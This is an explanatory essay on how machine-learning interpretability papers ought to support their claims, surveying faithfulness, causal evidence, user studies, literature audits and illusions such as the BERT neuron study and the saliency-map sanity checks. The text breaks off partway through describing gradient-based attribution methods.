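# What an interpretability paper should report: accuracy, explanation consistency and user outcomes

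## What does an interpretability paper claim, and what evidence could support it?

Interpretability is the part of machine-learning research that tries to explain how models reach their outputs. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. In a neural network, the kind of model behind current image classifiers and chatbots, there can be billions of these numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them why a given input led to a given output. Developers design the training process, but they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. An interpretability method takes a model and returns an explanation, which may be a heat map, a label for an internal component, a wiring diagram or a written reason.

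Not every model needs to be explained. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give postal code sorting as a case where people accept a system without explanations, either because mistakes have minor consequences or because long use has shown that the system works. They argue that explanations become valuable when the problem given to the model is incompletely specified. For example, a bank cannot write down everything it means by a fair loan decision, and engineers cannot list every situation in which a complex system might fail. A person who can see the reasons for a model's output has some chance of catching problems that the test score doesn't measure.

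Researchers disagree about what counts as success in interpretability. Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain, or present in understandable terms, to a human. For Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, it means using a model to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in data. For Sharkey and colleagues, understanding a network means knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal. A method could do well by one of these definitions and badly by the others, since an explanation that is clear to a lay reader may be useless for predicting the network's next output. Readers therefore learn very little from the bare claim that a model has become "more interpretable".

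### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

Murdoch and colleagues distinguish two approaches to interpretability. In the model-based approach, researchers restrict the form of the model so that people can read it. In the post hoc approach, they train whatever model predicts best and then apply a method that extracts information from it.

One readable model is a seven-line list of rules for estimating the one-year risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. An algorithm learned the list from the records of 12,586 patients. The first line gives a patient over 60 with hemiplegia (paralysis of one side of the body) a risk of 58.9 per cent. The last gives a risk of 8.7 per cent to a patient who meets none of the six conditions above it. A doctor can apply the whole list in her head, and the explanation cannot misdescribe the model because the list is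 both.

Few problems are that simple. For images and language, complicated networks usually predict much better than any model a person could read, so researchers turn to post hoc explanation methods. These methods leave the network's predictions unchanged, so the network's accuracy is no evidence for an explanation method added later. A paper that reports both can easily give the opposite impression.

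Readable models also need evaluation. In *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, Pinto and Paquette (2024) argue that even a decision tree or a linear regression needs some explanation for its user, because somebody has to convey what the coefficients mean and how they interact. A teacher may not understand a model that a statistician can read easily.

### Four methods, applied to a spam filter

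Suppose an email service uses a neural network to decide which messages are spam. As the network processes a message, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. Three of the four methods below work directly on the network's internals.

Feature attribution gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to one output. For a blocked message, it might give "prize" a high score and "Tuesday" a score near zero. When the input is an image, researchers draw the scores over it as a heat map, called a saliency map.

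A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to test whether the activations contain a particular piece of information. For example, they might label a few thousand messages by whether the sender asks for money, then test whether a probe can predict the label from the filter's activations. If it can, the information is present, but the filter may not use it.

Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents the activations using only a few of its many features at a time. Researchers hope that each feature has one meaning. If a feature is active mostly on messages that set a deadline, for example, a researcher might label it "urgency".

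A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. In the spam filter, it might consist of one component that responds to unfamiliar senders, another that responds to payment requests, and the connections through which they together raise the spam score. Researchers usually test a circuit by ablation, which means switching parts off and seeing how the output changes.

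These methods answer different questions. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a progression of three questions: whether a network encodes a property, which a probe can address; whether a component causes a behaviour, which requires an intervention; and what algorithm connects input and output, which circuit analysis aims to find. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes a sharper distinction, saying that saliency maps, written rationales and linear probes can be useful clues but that none is a mechanistic explanation by itself.

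### Four kinds of claim

Imagine now that the researchers who studied the spam filter write that their method "makes the filter interpretable". They could be claiming any of these things:

- The filter sorts messages well.
- The explanation describes what the filter computes.
- The finding is reliable, so that other researchers making other reasonable choices would reach it too.
- The explanation helps someone, such as an administrator who must decide whether to release a blocked message.

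Evidence for good performance is the most familiar kind. Researchers run the filter on messages that were not in its training data and count the errors. Murdoch and colleagues want more than an average error rate, since a model may fail mostly on one class of cases. They also would not trust interpretations of a model that changes dramatically when it is retrained on slightly less data. Researchers can also test the filter on messages from a new source or in a new style.

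Researchers who claim that an explanation describes a model must show that it is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computes. There are several formulas for scoring faithfulness, but how much evidence a paper needs depends first on how it words its claim. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, which has rungs for association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from a lower rung is not enough to support a claim on a higher one. The paper's running example is refusal, when a chatbot declines a harmful request. If a layer's activations predict refusal, a researcher has found an association and can claim that refusal is decodable from that layer. If she intervenes by overwriting the activations and the rate of refusal changes, she can claim that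 changes here affect refusal under the conditions she tested. She can't claim that she has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold against new tricks for getting round the chatbot's refusals. A counterfactual claim is about a single case, for example that a particular change to the activations would have produced a refusal to a prompt that in fact drew a harmful answer.

By this standard, the usual methods support modest claims. A trained sparse autoencoder gives a compact way of rewriting activations with little error, but another rewriting might do equally well. If a feature's label predicts where the feature will become active in new text, that is evidence for the label, but the feature may still have no effect on the output. When researchers ablate a circuit and the behaviour changes, they have shown an effect on the prompts they tried, but not that the circuit alone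 produces the behaviour. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) applies similar caution to attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between positions in a text. Even if a head matters to the model's behaviour, carries readable information and can be ablated reversibly, researchers would still need matched interventional tests before giving it a semantic role. Sharkey and colleagues argue that a description of a component is a hypothesis and should be judged by how well it predicts the network's behaviour. They add that researchers in the field have commonly mistaken hypotheses for conclusions.

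A single analysis can't show whether its conclusion is reliable. Someone has to repeat it with another random seed, another sample of data or another defensible choice of method and check whether the conclusion holds. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that circuit-level conclusions can vary widely under such changes. When the analysis was varied within defensible limits, 47.9 per cent of the results placed the source of one model's behaviour on one task in its early layers and 43.6 per cent placed it in its late layers. When circuit size was also considered, two analyses picked at random yielded different claims about 73 per cent of the time.

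Supporting the claim that an explanation helps someone requires deciding which people it should help and taking measurements on them. Pinto and Paquette treat faithfulness and intelligibility as independent conditions, both of which a useful explanation must meet to some minimum degree. The administrator may understand an explanation that is not true of the filter, and an accurate circuit diagram may not help her understand the message in front of her.

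### Predictive accuracy, descriptive accuracy and relevance

Murdoch and colleagues use three criteria to judge interpretations: predictive accuracy, descriptive accuracy and relevance. They treat an interpretation as a statement about the world that a researcher reaches through a model, so errors can enter at two points. The model may poorly approximate the relationships in the data, and predictive accuracy measures how well it approximates them. The interpretation method may also poorly approximate what the model learned, and descriptive accuracy is the degree to which the method objectively captures those learned relationships. An interpretation is relevant (they write "relevancy") if it "provides insight for a particular audience into a chosen domain problem". A patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want different interpretations of the same genomic model, but the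 interpretations they get should be consistent.

One of their examples shows why the criteria have to stay apart. Researchers used the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, with 46 features for each, to predict the risk of death. They chose a model of this form:

$$\text{score} = c + \sum_{k=1}^{46} h_k(x_k) + \sum_{k<m} h_{km}(x_k, x_m)$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_{46}$ are the patient's features, $c$ is a constant, and the score is the expected outcome, converted to a scale on which the separate contributions add up. Each $h_k$ is a curve for one feature and each $h_{km}$ is a heat map for a pair of features, so a person can inspect them one at a time. The researchers found that the model associated asthma with a *lower* risk of dying. Asthma actually raises the risk, but the patients with asthma in these records had all received aggressive care, which had lowered their risk. A hospital that gave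 priority to the patients with the highest predicted risk would have moved patients with asthma down the queue.

The model had captured a real pattern in the records, and the explanation described the model correctly, but the model was still unsafe for deciding which patients needed a hospital bed. The case also raises a problem for Pinto and Paquette's framework, in which plausibility, the degree to which an explanation fits human intuition, is a prerequisite for intelligibility and so for usefulness. The asthma finding was useful because it was implausible to anyone who knew medicine. Pinto and Paquette do accept that a faithful but implausible explanation is a sign of a fault in the model, which seems inconsistent with calling plausibility a prerequisite.

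Murdoch and colleagues count a new interpretation method as an improvement only if it improves at least one of the three criteria without unduly harming the others. Predictive accuracy is easy to measure, but descriptive accuracy is much harder, and researchers often rely on a few chosen examples that look reasonable. Murdoch and colleagues call this practice limited and unfalsifiable, and they see more promise in simulation. A researcher generates a large amount of data from a simple process they have specified, trains a model until it predicts new data almost perfectly, and then checks whether the interpretation method recovers the process. The check relies on the inference that a model that predicts this well has probably learned at least some of the true process. Success on a simple invented process also may not carry over to a messy real one.

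The strongest evidence of relevance is that someone has used the method to solve a problem in the field concerned. Murdoch and colleagues cite a study that extracted biologically meaningful interactions between genes in the fruit-fly embryo from a trained model with 80 per cent accuracy. They rank studies with paid online workers second, because a general audience replaces the specialists who would use the explanation.

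### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim address the same difficulty with application-grounded evaluation, which tests explanations with real users doing a real task. If researchers build explanations to help doctors diagnose a disease, they should test them by having doctors diagnose patients with them. If they build a system that gives homework hints, they should measure how students do on a test afterwards. An important baseline is how much an explanation written by another person would help.

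Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people but simplifies the task so that lay participants can take part. In forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they must say what change to the input would alter the output. Pinto and Paquette used both in a questionnaire about a network that detects when students using algebra software are "gaming the system". Participants saw a grid recording five consecutive actions by a student, next to the patterns that the network had learned to associate with gaming. They had to say whether the network would flag the student or, in other questions, which single edit to the grid would reverse the result.

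Functionally grounded evaluation uses no human participants. Researchers choose a measurable stand-in for explanation quality, such as the number of features in a model, and show that their method scores better on it than competing methods. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate when earlier experiments with people have already validated the stand-in, or when a method is still immature. Without such experiments, a paper that reports a sparser model has not shown that the model's explanations are better.

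Their rule for choosing among the levels is that "the claim of the research should match the type of the evaluation". Readers would object to a paper about reliability that cited only accuracy statistics, and they should also object to a paper that claims to help doctors but reports only a sparsity score.

The evidence has to match the claim quite closely. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) concerns misleading cues in training data that a model has come to rely on. Earlier work had found that some feature attributions could reveal such a cue, but the experimenters knew beforehand what the cue was. A practitioner who does not know what she is looking for has a harder task, so the earlier results are weak evidence that she will find the cue.

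The three levels also support different claims, so they don't rank evidence from weak to strong. A trial with doctors is the best evidence that an explanation helps doctors. But as Pinto and Paquette note, application-grounded evaluation does not directly test faithfulness, so a homework hint could raise test scores while misdescribing the model that produced it. They think forward simulation better captures both faithfulness and intelligibility, because participants would struggle to predict the model's output from an explanation that is false or that they cannot follow. If the model is simple enough, though, participants may succeed by matching patterns mechanically, without knowing what the model is for.

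### Birds, dogs and backgrounds

A high accuracy score does not show which features a model relies on. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) shows this with a network trained to tell birds from dogs, using images that placed every bird against the sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network scored 97 per cent on pictures of sky and bamboo that contained no animals. Such a network could also do extremely well on a test set of birds and dogs with the same backgrounds, and nobody could tell from that score that it was relying on the backgrounds.

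Checking whether a saliency map reveals the network's reliance on backgrounds tests descriptive accuracy, and the experimenters could do this only because they had introduced the flaw themselves. To find out whether the maps helped people, they showed participants the output of three attribution methods and asked how strongly they would recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Participants gave a normal model adequate ratings and clearly rejected models with other kinds of fault. Their ratings of the network that relied on backgrounds varied more, and they did not clearly reject it.

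## What do interpretability papers report at present?

Several research groups have estimated how many interpretability papers test explanations on people. Their estimates range from 0.7 per cent to about 20 per cent, and differ mostly because the groups counted different sets of papers. They agree much more closely that researchers usually introduce a new method and support it with automatic scores or a few examples.

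All of these counts rely on what researchers wrote down. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026), an audit of five papers, includes the caveat that a methods section can establish what a paper states but not what the researchers did. The same is true of the other counts. A team may have run a control and left it out of the paper, so its absence is not a good reason to accuse anyone of carelessness. This limit matters less to a reader deciding whether to believe a claim, since she can't rely on a test that nobody reported.

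### New methods and automatic tests

*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of interpretability papers at recent machine-learning conferences. It covers six meetings of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the field's main general conferences, held between 2023 and 2025. Moshkovitz and colleagues searched the abstracts for words such as "explainability" and "interpretable", then used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to pick out the papers that were mainly about explaining models, which left 617. Gemini then answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each one.

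It classed 77 per cent of the papers as proposing a new method. Only 11 per cent claimed to define interpretability or explainability formally, even though about 20 per cent emphasised theory. Moshkovitz and colleagues looked more closely and found that the theory typically dealt with peripheral issues. Faithfulness was the most common property to test, with 56 per cent of papers claiming an experiment on it, while 11 per cent claimed a user study.

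The questions covered what each paper claimed, not whether the claim was well supported, so a paper with one weak faithfulness test counts towards the 56 per cent just as a paper with four careful ones does.

The language model also classified 76 per cent of papers as claiming to demonstrate a concrete practical effect, such as finding faults in a model or improving its performance. Since only 11 per cent included a user study, at least 65 per cent of all the papers must have claimed a practical effect without one. Sometimes that is reasonable. If researchers use an explanation to find a misleading cue, remove the cue and retrain the model, a test score can show the improvement, but not whether anyone outside the research team would have found the cue.

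Some of these papers did not need a user study. Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticise methods meant to be useful to someone, not work that studies the inside of a network for scientific understanding. The 617 papers they surveyed include both kinds. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal components and how they produce its behaviour, made up 8 per cent of the sample at ICML 2023 and 30 per cent at ICLR 2025. The figure of 11 per cent probably understates how often researchers run user studies when their claims call for them, though the survey does not show by how much.

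### How many papers test explanations on people?

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) give the lowest estimate, in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. With a librarian's help, they searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, and found 18,254 papers and preprints with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract. A second search kept only the 253 that also had a word like "human" or "user" shortly before a word like "evaluation", "test", "feedback" or "interview". Three people scored each paper, and the team excluded 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 contained some kind of human study, which is 0.7 per cent of the original 18,254.

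The second search is the weak point because its list of phrases omits "user study", which is probably the most common name for what the team wanted to count. A paper whose abstract described "a user study with 40 radiologists" would be counted as having no human evidence unless it also matched another phrase on the list. So would a paper that described its experiment only in the main text. The figure of 128 papers with human evidence is therefore a minimum. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) covers 82 papers with user evaluations in healthcare alone, and it would be surprising if one field accounted for nearly two-thirds of all such papers.

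Suh and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, arguing that even if their search were wrong by a factor of ten, only 7 per cent of papers would have tested their methods on people. That seems a fair defence of their general point, but not of the paper's title.

Their results also show that the share of papers with human studies depends heavily on the denominator. The same 128 studies make up 0.7 per cent of everything the first search found, which includes papers on any subject whose abstracts mention explainable AI. They make up 54 per cent of the on-topic papers that passed the second search, which had all mentioned something like user feedback. Nearly half of the papers in this second group still contained no human study.

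Moshkovitz and colleagues repeated their count on papers from CVPR 2025, a computer-vision conference, and ACL 2025, a language-processing conference, and found user studies in between 19 and 20 per cent of the relevant papers at each. They note that user studies are more common at conferences on human-computer interaction, which they did not include. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), an earlier review, covered more than 300 papers from seven years of major AI conferences. One in five of those papers evaluated their method with users, and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence.

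| Count | Papers in the denominator | Share with a human study |
|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 with explainability terms in the title or abstract | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR | 11% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 187 from CVPR and ACL | 19–20% |
| Nauta and colleagues | More than 300 that introduce an explanation method | About 20% |
| Suh and colleagues | 237 on-topic papers that also mention something like user evaluation | 54% |

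Nauta and colleagues counted only papers that introduced an explanation method, and the two reviews drew on different sets of conferences, so the difference between one in five in the older review and 11 per cent in the newer one does not show a decline. Counts of fewer papers vary even more. Suh and colleagues cite one by Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, who found no empirical testing in any of 23 papers from a 2017 workshop, and one by Wells and Bednarz, who found user testing in 8 of 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning.

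Human studies may also be poor. Of the 128 that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many used college students to test tools meant for pilots, doctors or security experts, and some had only two or three experts. Participants often did little more than say whether they thought the output was explainable, or compare it with an alternative that contained obvious errors. A yes to the first question shows that people liked the explanation, but doesn't show that it helped them do anything.

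### One method and a few good examples

Researchers who apply interpretability methods to scientific problems have different habits. In *Position*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) studied genomics, where scientists train networks on DNA, RNA and protein data and then ask which parts of a sequence drove a prediction. They searched the Web of Science database for papers from 2010 to 2025 and used a language model to extract information from the full text of all 3,575 results.

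In 86 per cent of the papers, researchers used only one interpretability method. Nearly half relied on someone looking at the highlighted regions and judging whether they made biological sense. Most papers presented one to three successes, typically without reporting how many cases the researchers had looked at or whether any had failed. Researchers checked an interpretation with a laboratory experiment in only 2.81 per cent of the papers, or about 100.

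The small number of successes is the most worrying of these findings. Suppose a method highlights the right stretch of DNA in 5 per cent of sequences. A researcher with 1,000 sequences would have about 50 good pictures to choose from, and three of them would look as convincing as three from a method that was nearly always right. Zhou and colleagues found in their own benchmark that such failures are common on some tasks.

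However, some of the 3,575 papers in their sample probably treat interpretation as a side issue. The search accepted any abstract that contained "attention mechanism" alongside a biological term and a machine-learning term, and attention is a standard part of many networks whether or not anyone uses it to explain them. Three examples may be enough for a paper whose main contribution is a better predictor, provided its authors don't draw biological conclusions from them.

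Subramonyam and Hullman (2023), in *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, avoided that problem by selecting papers according to what they claimed. They studied interactive visualisation tools meant to help experts build and repair machine-learning models. From 414 papers, they kept the 76 that explained how a tool could lead to a change in a model and included some form of evaluation. They read 52 of these closely, spending two to three hours on each.

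In 27 of the 52 papers, someone made a change after using the tool, for example by relabelling training data or removing a layer of a network. Often this person was an author working through an example, and only 15 papers described an action by an expert. Only 19 described or measured how the change affected the model, so more than 60 per cent gave no concrete evidence of an effect. Subramonyam and Hullman had already excluded papers with no evaluation, so visualisation research as a whole may well report such evidence even less often.

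The evaluations also covered a narrow range of people and data. Many papers relied on familiar image collections, and the preparatory studies with experts had between 2 and 20 participants. In three papers, the authors took part as experts. Stanford HAI's *Shortcomings of Visualizations for Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (2023), an article about the review, criticizes the fact that testers had often helped design the tool. Such testers already know what each part of the display is for, unlike a new user.

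### Causal claims and their assumptions

Mechanistic interpretability papers often claim that a component causes a behaviour. Such a claim needs assumptions that allow the evidence to distinguish one mechanism from the alternatives. For instance, if researchers overwrite part of a network's activations and its answer changes, they must assume that the intervention did not activate another, normally inactive route to the answer. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, looked for statements of such assumptions in ten papers, including several of the best known in the field.

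None of the ten papers had a section devoted to such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five papers used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without separately stating what would make the inference valid. Three more did something similar but added caveats. The other two, which were written to criticise existing methods, clearly separated the score from the inference. One person did all the coding and the sample was not random, so these numbers cannot be generalised to the field.

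Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers, and they report that none contains a dedicated section on assumptions. But the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method, so they would not have seen such a section in the body of a paper. This second audit is useful evidence of what authors mention in their abstracts, but it adds little to the evidence about the papers themselves.

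### Can a language model do the counting?

Two of the largest surveys rely on a language model to read the papers. To check the model's answers, Moshkovitz and colleagues drew 25 random pairs of a paper and a question, answered each question by hand, and agreed with the model on 22 (88 per cent). With a sample that small, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be between about 70 and 96 per cent. With 20 different questions, each got only about one check on average, and nobody knows how well the model recognises a user study.

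If the language model misjudged 12 per cent of papers on every question, and all its mistakes on a question were in the same direction, the true share of papers proposing new methods would lie between 65 and 89 per cent, still a clear majority. The share claiming faithfulness tests would lie between 44 and 68 per cent, so it would be unsafe to conclude that most papers test faithfulness. The share with user studies would lie between almost zero and 23 per cent. It is therefore safe to conclude that only a minority of papers include user studies, and Nauta and colleagues' figure of one in five supports this, but the figure of 11 per cent could be wrong by a factor of two.

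The results barely changed from one conference to the next, with user studies always between 8 and 12 per cent. Moshkovitz and colleagues call the trends remarkably stable. This stability rules out one odd conference as the cause, but the results would also be stable if a language model made the same mistake for every conference.

Zhou and colleagues were more careful. They gave their language model ten worked examples, then had it reread every paper and correct its first answers. One of them checked a random sample of 100 papers and agreed with the model on the number of methods in 100 per cent of them, the type of validation in 96 per cent, the number of examples in 97 per cent and whether the paper reported a failure in 99 per cent, an average of 98 per cent. Errors of that size barely affect the finding that 86 per cent of papers used one method, but they could matter for the count of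 papers that include laboratory experiments. Only about three such papers would be expected in a random sample of 100, so the check provides very little evidence about whether the model can identify them.

Raw agreement also overstates a coder's reliability when one answer is much more common than the other. If 11 per cent of papers have a user study, a program that always answered "no" would agree with a perfect reader on 89 per cent of them. Lin and Liu therefore report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 when two coders always agree and 0 when they do no better than chance. Their two human coders agreed on the type of claim in the abstract for 80 per cent of papers (kappa 0.56), but on whether the authors had disclosed their assumptions for only 57 per cent (kappa 0.26). The coders could not settle whether an informal remark about limitations counted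 as disclosure.

So people don't provide a perfect standard either, and the wording of a question may matter as much as who answers it. Readers can easily tell whether a paper used one method or three, but whether it tested "the faithfulness of explanations" depends on what they accept as a test. A single agreement figure for a whole survey doesn't show this difference between questions.

### What people check when they use these methods

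Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people who had used post hoc explanation methods in a recent project. They often call these respondents practitioners, but 24 worked at universities. To check that their explanations were correct, 44 per cent of respondents said they had compared them with expert knowledge, 35 per cent had used a quantitative measure and 12 per cent had run a user study. Respondents could choose more than one answer. Eight had not checked at all, and five of those eight thought their explanations would be correct because the explanations matched what they had expected to see.

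A match with expectations is a bad reason to trust an explanation. The asthma finding was surprising but described its model correctly. A person who accepts any explanation that matches her expectations will tend to miss cases where the explanation looks plausible but the model relies on something else.

Of the 34 respondents, 44 per cent said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation, yet 76 per cent said the method had helped them moderately or significantly. Both could be true, since an explanation can prompt a useful idea even when nobody has verified it. But Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who had found explanations helpful may have been more willing to answer the survey, and that earlier research found some practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. Each respondent accounts for about three percentage points, so small differences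 between the answers are not meaningful.

### Why researchers report so little

The most obvious reason to avoid user studies is that they are slow and expensive. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest, from anecdote, that this deters machine-learning researchers, and Zhou and colleagues say much the same of laboratory experiments. Suh and colleagues mention two other objections, that human participants are biased and that a representative group is hard to assemble. They reply that the standard datasets for measuring accuracy have the same faults and took a lot of work to collect, but researchers still use them.

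Cost can't fully explain these omissions, though. It costs little to run a second explanation method, say how the examples in a figure were chosen, or state the assumptions behind a causal claim. Zhou and colleagues list the first two as low-effort steps in their guidelines, yet most of the genomics papers they surveyed used only one explanation method.

Habit and professional reward probably explain more. In the survey of 34 users, 53 per cent had picked a method because it was easy to implement or well documented and 47 per cent because it was popular, while 29 per cent cited the rigorous research behind it. Conference reviewers can also easily recognise a new method as a contribution, while a careful test of an old one may look like supporting material. Moshkovitz and colleagues want reviewers to give credit for defining a problem well and designing a good evaluation, and they offer a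 checklist. Suh and colleagues want reviewers to challenge papers that claim explainability with little or no evidence. These diagnoses are reasonable, but the surveys did not measure incentives directly, for instance by comparing how reviewers score papers with and without user studies.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also consider the more optimistic view that researchers should keep inventing methods and let the standards follow, as in deep learning, where working systems came well before any theory of why they worked. They answer that interpretability lacks the shared tests on which deep learning researchers could see their predictions improve. Those tests let researchers discard the ideas that failed even when they did not understand the ones that succeeded.

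## Why is a visualisation without a task or an audience not enough?

Unlike a score on a shared test, a visualisation rarely counts as evidence against the method that produced it. Suppose researchers lay a saliency map over a photograph of a cat, see that it is brightest over the ears, and conclude that the network recognises cats by their ears. Most readers will agree, because ears are a sensible thing to look at. If the map had been brightest over the whiskers, the researchers would have concluded that the network uses whiskers, and most readers would have agreed with that too.

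Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that the field's reliance on such pictures has led to illusory progress. They object to intuitions that nobody has checked, but they want researchers to keep using visualisation and intuition, which they regard as the starting point for understanding. An evocative picture can make people feel strongly that they understand a network, whether or not it represents the network correctly, and people who feel they understand something have little reason to test it.

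Intuition is also a poor guide to neural networks because they work with hundreds or thousands of numbers at once. Leavitt and Morcos illustrate this with the bell curve. In one dimension, most values lie near the centre, but in a space with very many dimensions, most lie in a thin shell some distance from it, which is hard to guess from the familiar curve.

### Predictions that could fail

A hypothesis is falsifiable if some possible result would count against it. Leavitt and Morcos show what this requires by rewriting a vague hypothesis in steps. The hypothesis is about feature-selective neurons, which respond mainly to one kind of thing, such as curves.

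They first state that selective neurons are "the foundation" of how a network functions. Nobody can test this, because nobody knows what a network would look like if it were false. In their next version, they predict that researchers should find selective neurons if selectivity is important. This prediction could fail, but it is weak because some selective neurons might arise by chance and others might exist without mattering to the network. Showing the images that most activate a neuron supports a claim about as weak as this one.

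The third version predicts that ablating selective neurons will lower the network's accuracy. The final version also specifies which neurons to ablate, which images to test and how large an effect to expect. If the network depends on its curve neurons, removing them should reduce accuracy on round objects, and removing the most selective ones should reduce it most. If the network instead represents curves by a pattern spread over many neurons, removing that pattern should reduce accuracy more than removing single neurons. An experiment can now test which account is right.

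Researchers who tested such predictions have often had disappointing results. One well-known study found that a network trained to predict text one character at a time had a single neuron that tracked sentiment, or whether a text was positive or negative. Leavitt and Morcos cite a later experiment in which other researchers ablated this neuron and the network still detected sentiment almost as well as before. The neuron did track sentiment, but a reader who inferred that the network depended on it would have been wrong.

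Ablation is also an imperfect test, because the network learned its task with the neuron present. Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained networks with a penalty that discouraged neurons from responding selectively to one class of input. They found that this selectivity was largely unnecessary and that reducing it sometimes improved performance. However, one study of language models found that ablating neurons selective for linguistic features did more harm than ablating less selective ones. A picture of what a selective neuron responds to doesn't show whether the neuron matters, so researchers have to test that case by case.

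### The same neuron with three meanings

Authors also choose which pictures to show, and they may pick the most striking ones without meaning to mislead anyone. Even a fixed rule for picking examples can mislead. A common rule is to show the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, but *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) found that the neuron's apparent meaning then depends on which dataset the researcher searches.

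BERT is a language model that represents a sentence as a list of 768 numbers. Bolukbasi and colleagues treated each number as a neuron. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model and looked at the ten sentences from each collection that gave a neuron its highest values.

The sentences that most activated neuron 221 differed between datasets, even though the model was the same. In questions from the website Quora, they were about the meaning of songs, including one by Eric Clapton and one by Johnny Cash. A researcher who saw only these would probably have labelled it a song-title neuron. In passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

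To find out how common this was, the researchers judged sets of ten sentences, two people to a set, without knowing whether they were looking at top sentences or a random selection. Both people found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets of top sentences for neurons, but in only 14 per cent of the random sets. However, an average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Many papers would have missed this by stopping at the comparison with random sets, which appears to show that the neurons have meanings.

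Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested random directions, each an arbitrary mixture of all 768 numbers. Both judges found patterns in 82 per cent of these directions. Because they looked as meaningful as neurons, finding a pattern in a neuron was not evidence that the neuron was a special unit of meaning in BERT.

This happens largely because BERT places similar sentences close together, if we treat each sentence as a point in space. The sentences that score highest in any direction lie at the edge of the cloud of points, and they often resemble each other because they are neighbours. Another collection of text occupies a different part of the space, so different neighbouring sentences lie at its edge. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell which collection a sentence came from, and its high accuracy confirmed that the collections were separate.

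The study left open the possibility that BERT has stable directions of meaning. For some neurons, a particular word became steadily more or less common as activation rose. This happened for 23 to 30 per cent of the neuron-word pairs examined within a single collection, but for only 1.9 per cent in all four collections, which is still far more than chance would produce. So some associations were general, but a researcher working with one collection could not have told which.

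The main experiment covered only the final layer of one model, and the researchers checked earlier layers informally. Their advice to test an interpretation on several datasets is still easy to follow. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) partly addresses the problem. It studies neurons that predict a particular next word, which might be expected to behave more consistently than others, and finds that each neuron's top examples came from at least two sources. However, two sources may be similar, and the study did not cover what the neurons do when they are only moderately active.

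### Seeing what one expects

People can find patterns where there are none. In the BERT experiment, at least one judge found a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets, though both judges did in only 4. The judges also differed greatly in how many patterns they reported, with one averaging 0.56 per set of sentences and another 1.6.

These judges did not know which sets were random and had no favourite theory about a particular neuron. An author who already believes that a neuron detects song titles is in a worse position to judge. Leavitt and Morcos compare inspecting visualisations to a Rorschach test, in which people say what they see in an inkblot, because inspecting visualisations can reinforce what a researcher already believes.

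A favourable reaction from viewers is weak evidence that a visualisation explains anything. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022) cites a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer, who found that people were satisfied with "placebic" information. This has the form of an explanation but gives no real reason, as when someone asks to use a photocopier because they have to make copies. If that satisfies people, a colourful map over a photograph probably will too.

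### Saliency maps of networks that have learned nothing

A saliency map can highlight what a person would look at and still have almost nothing to do with what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a network's learned weights with random values and finding that some maps barely changed.

Most of the methods they tested start from the gradient, which measures how much the score for a class such as "bird" would change if a pixel changed slightly. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it works backwards through the network. GradCAM uses the last convolutional layer, one of the layers that scan an image for local patterns, and produces a coarser map. Guided GradCAM multiplies the maps from those two methods together. Integrated gradients adds up gradients over a series of versions of the image, from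 a blank baseline to the full picture, and multiplies the total by the difference between the image and the baseline.

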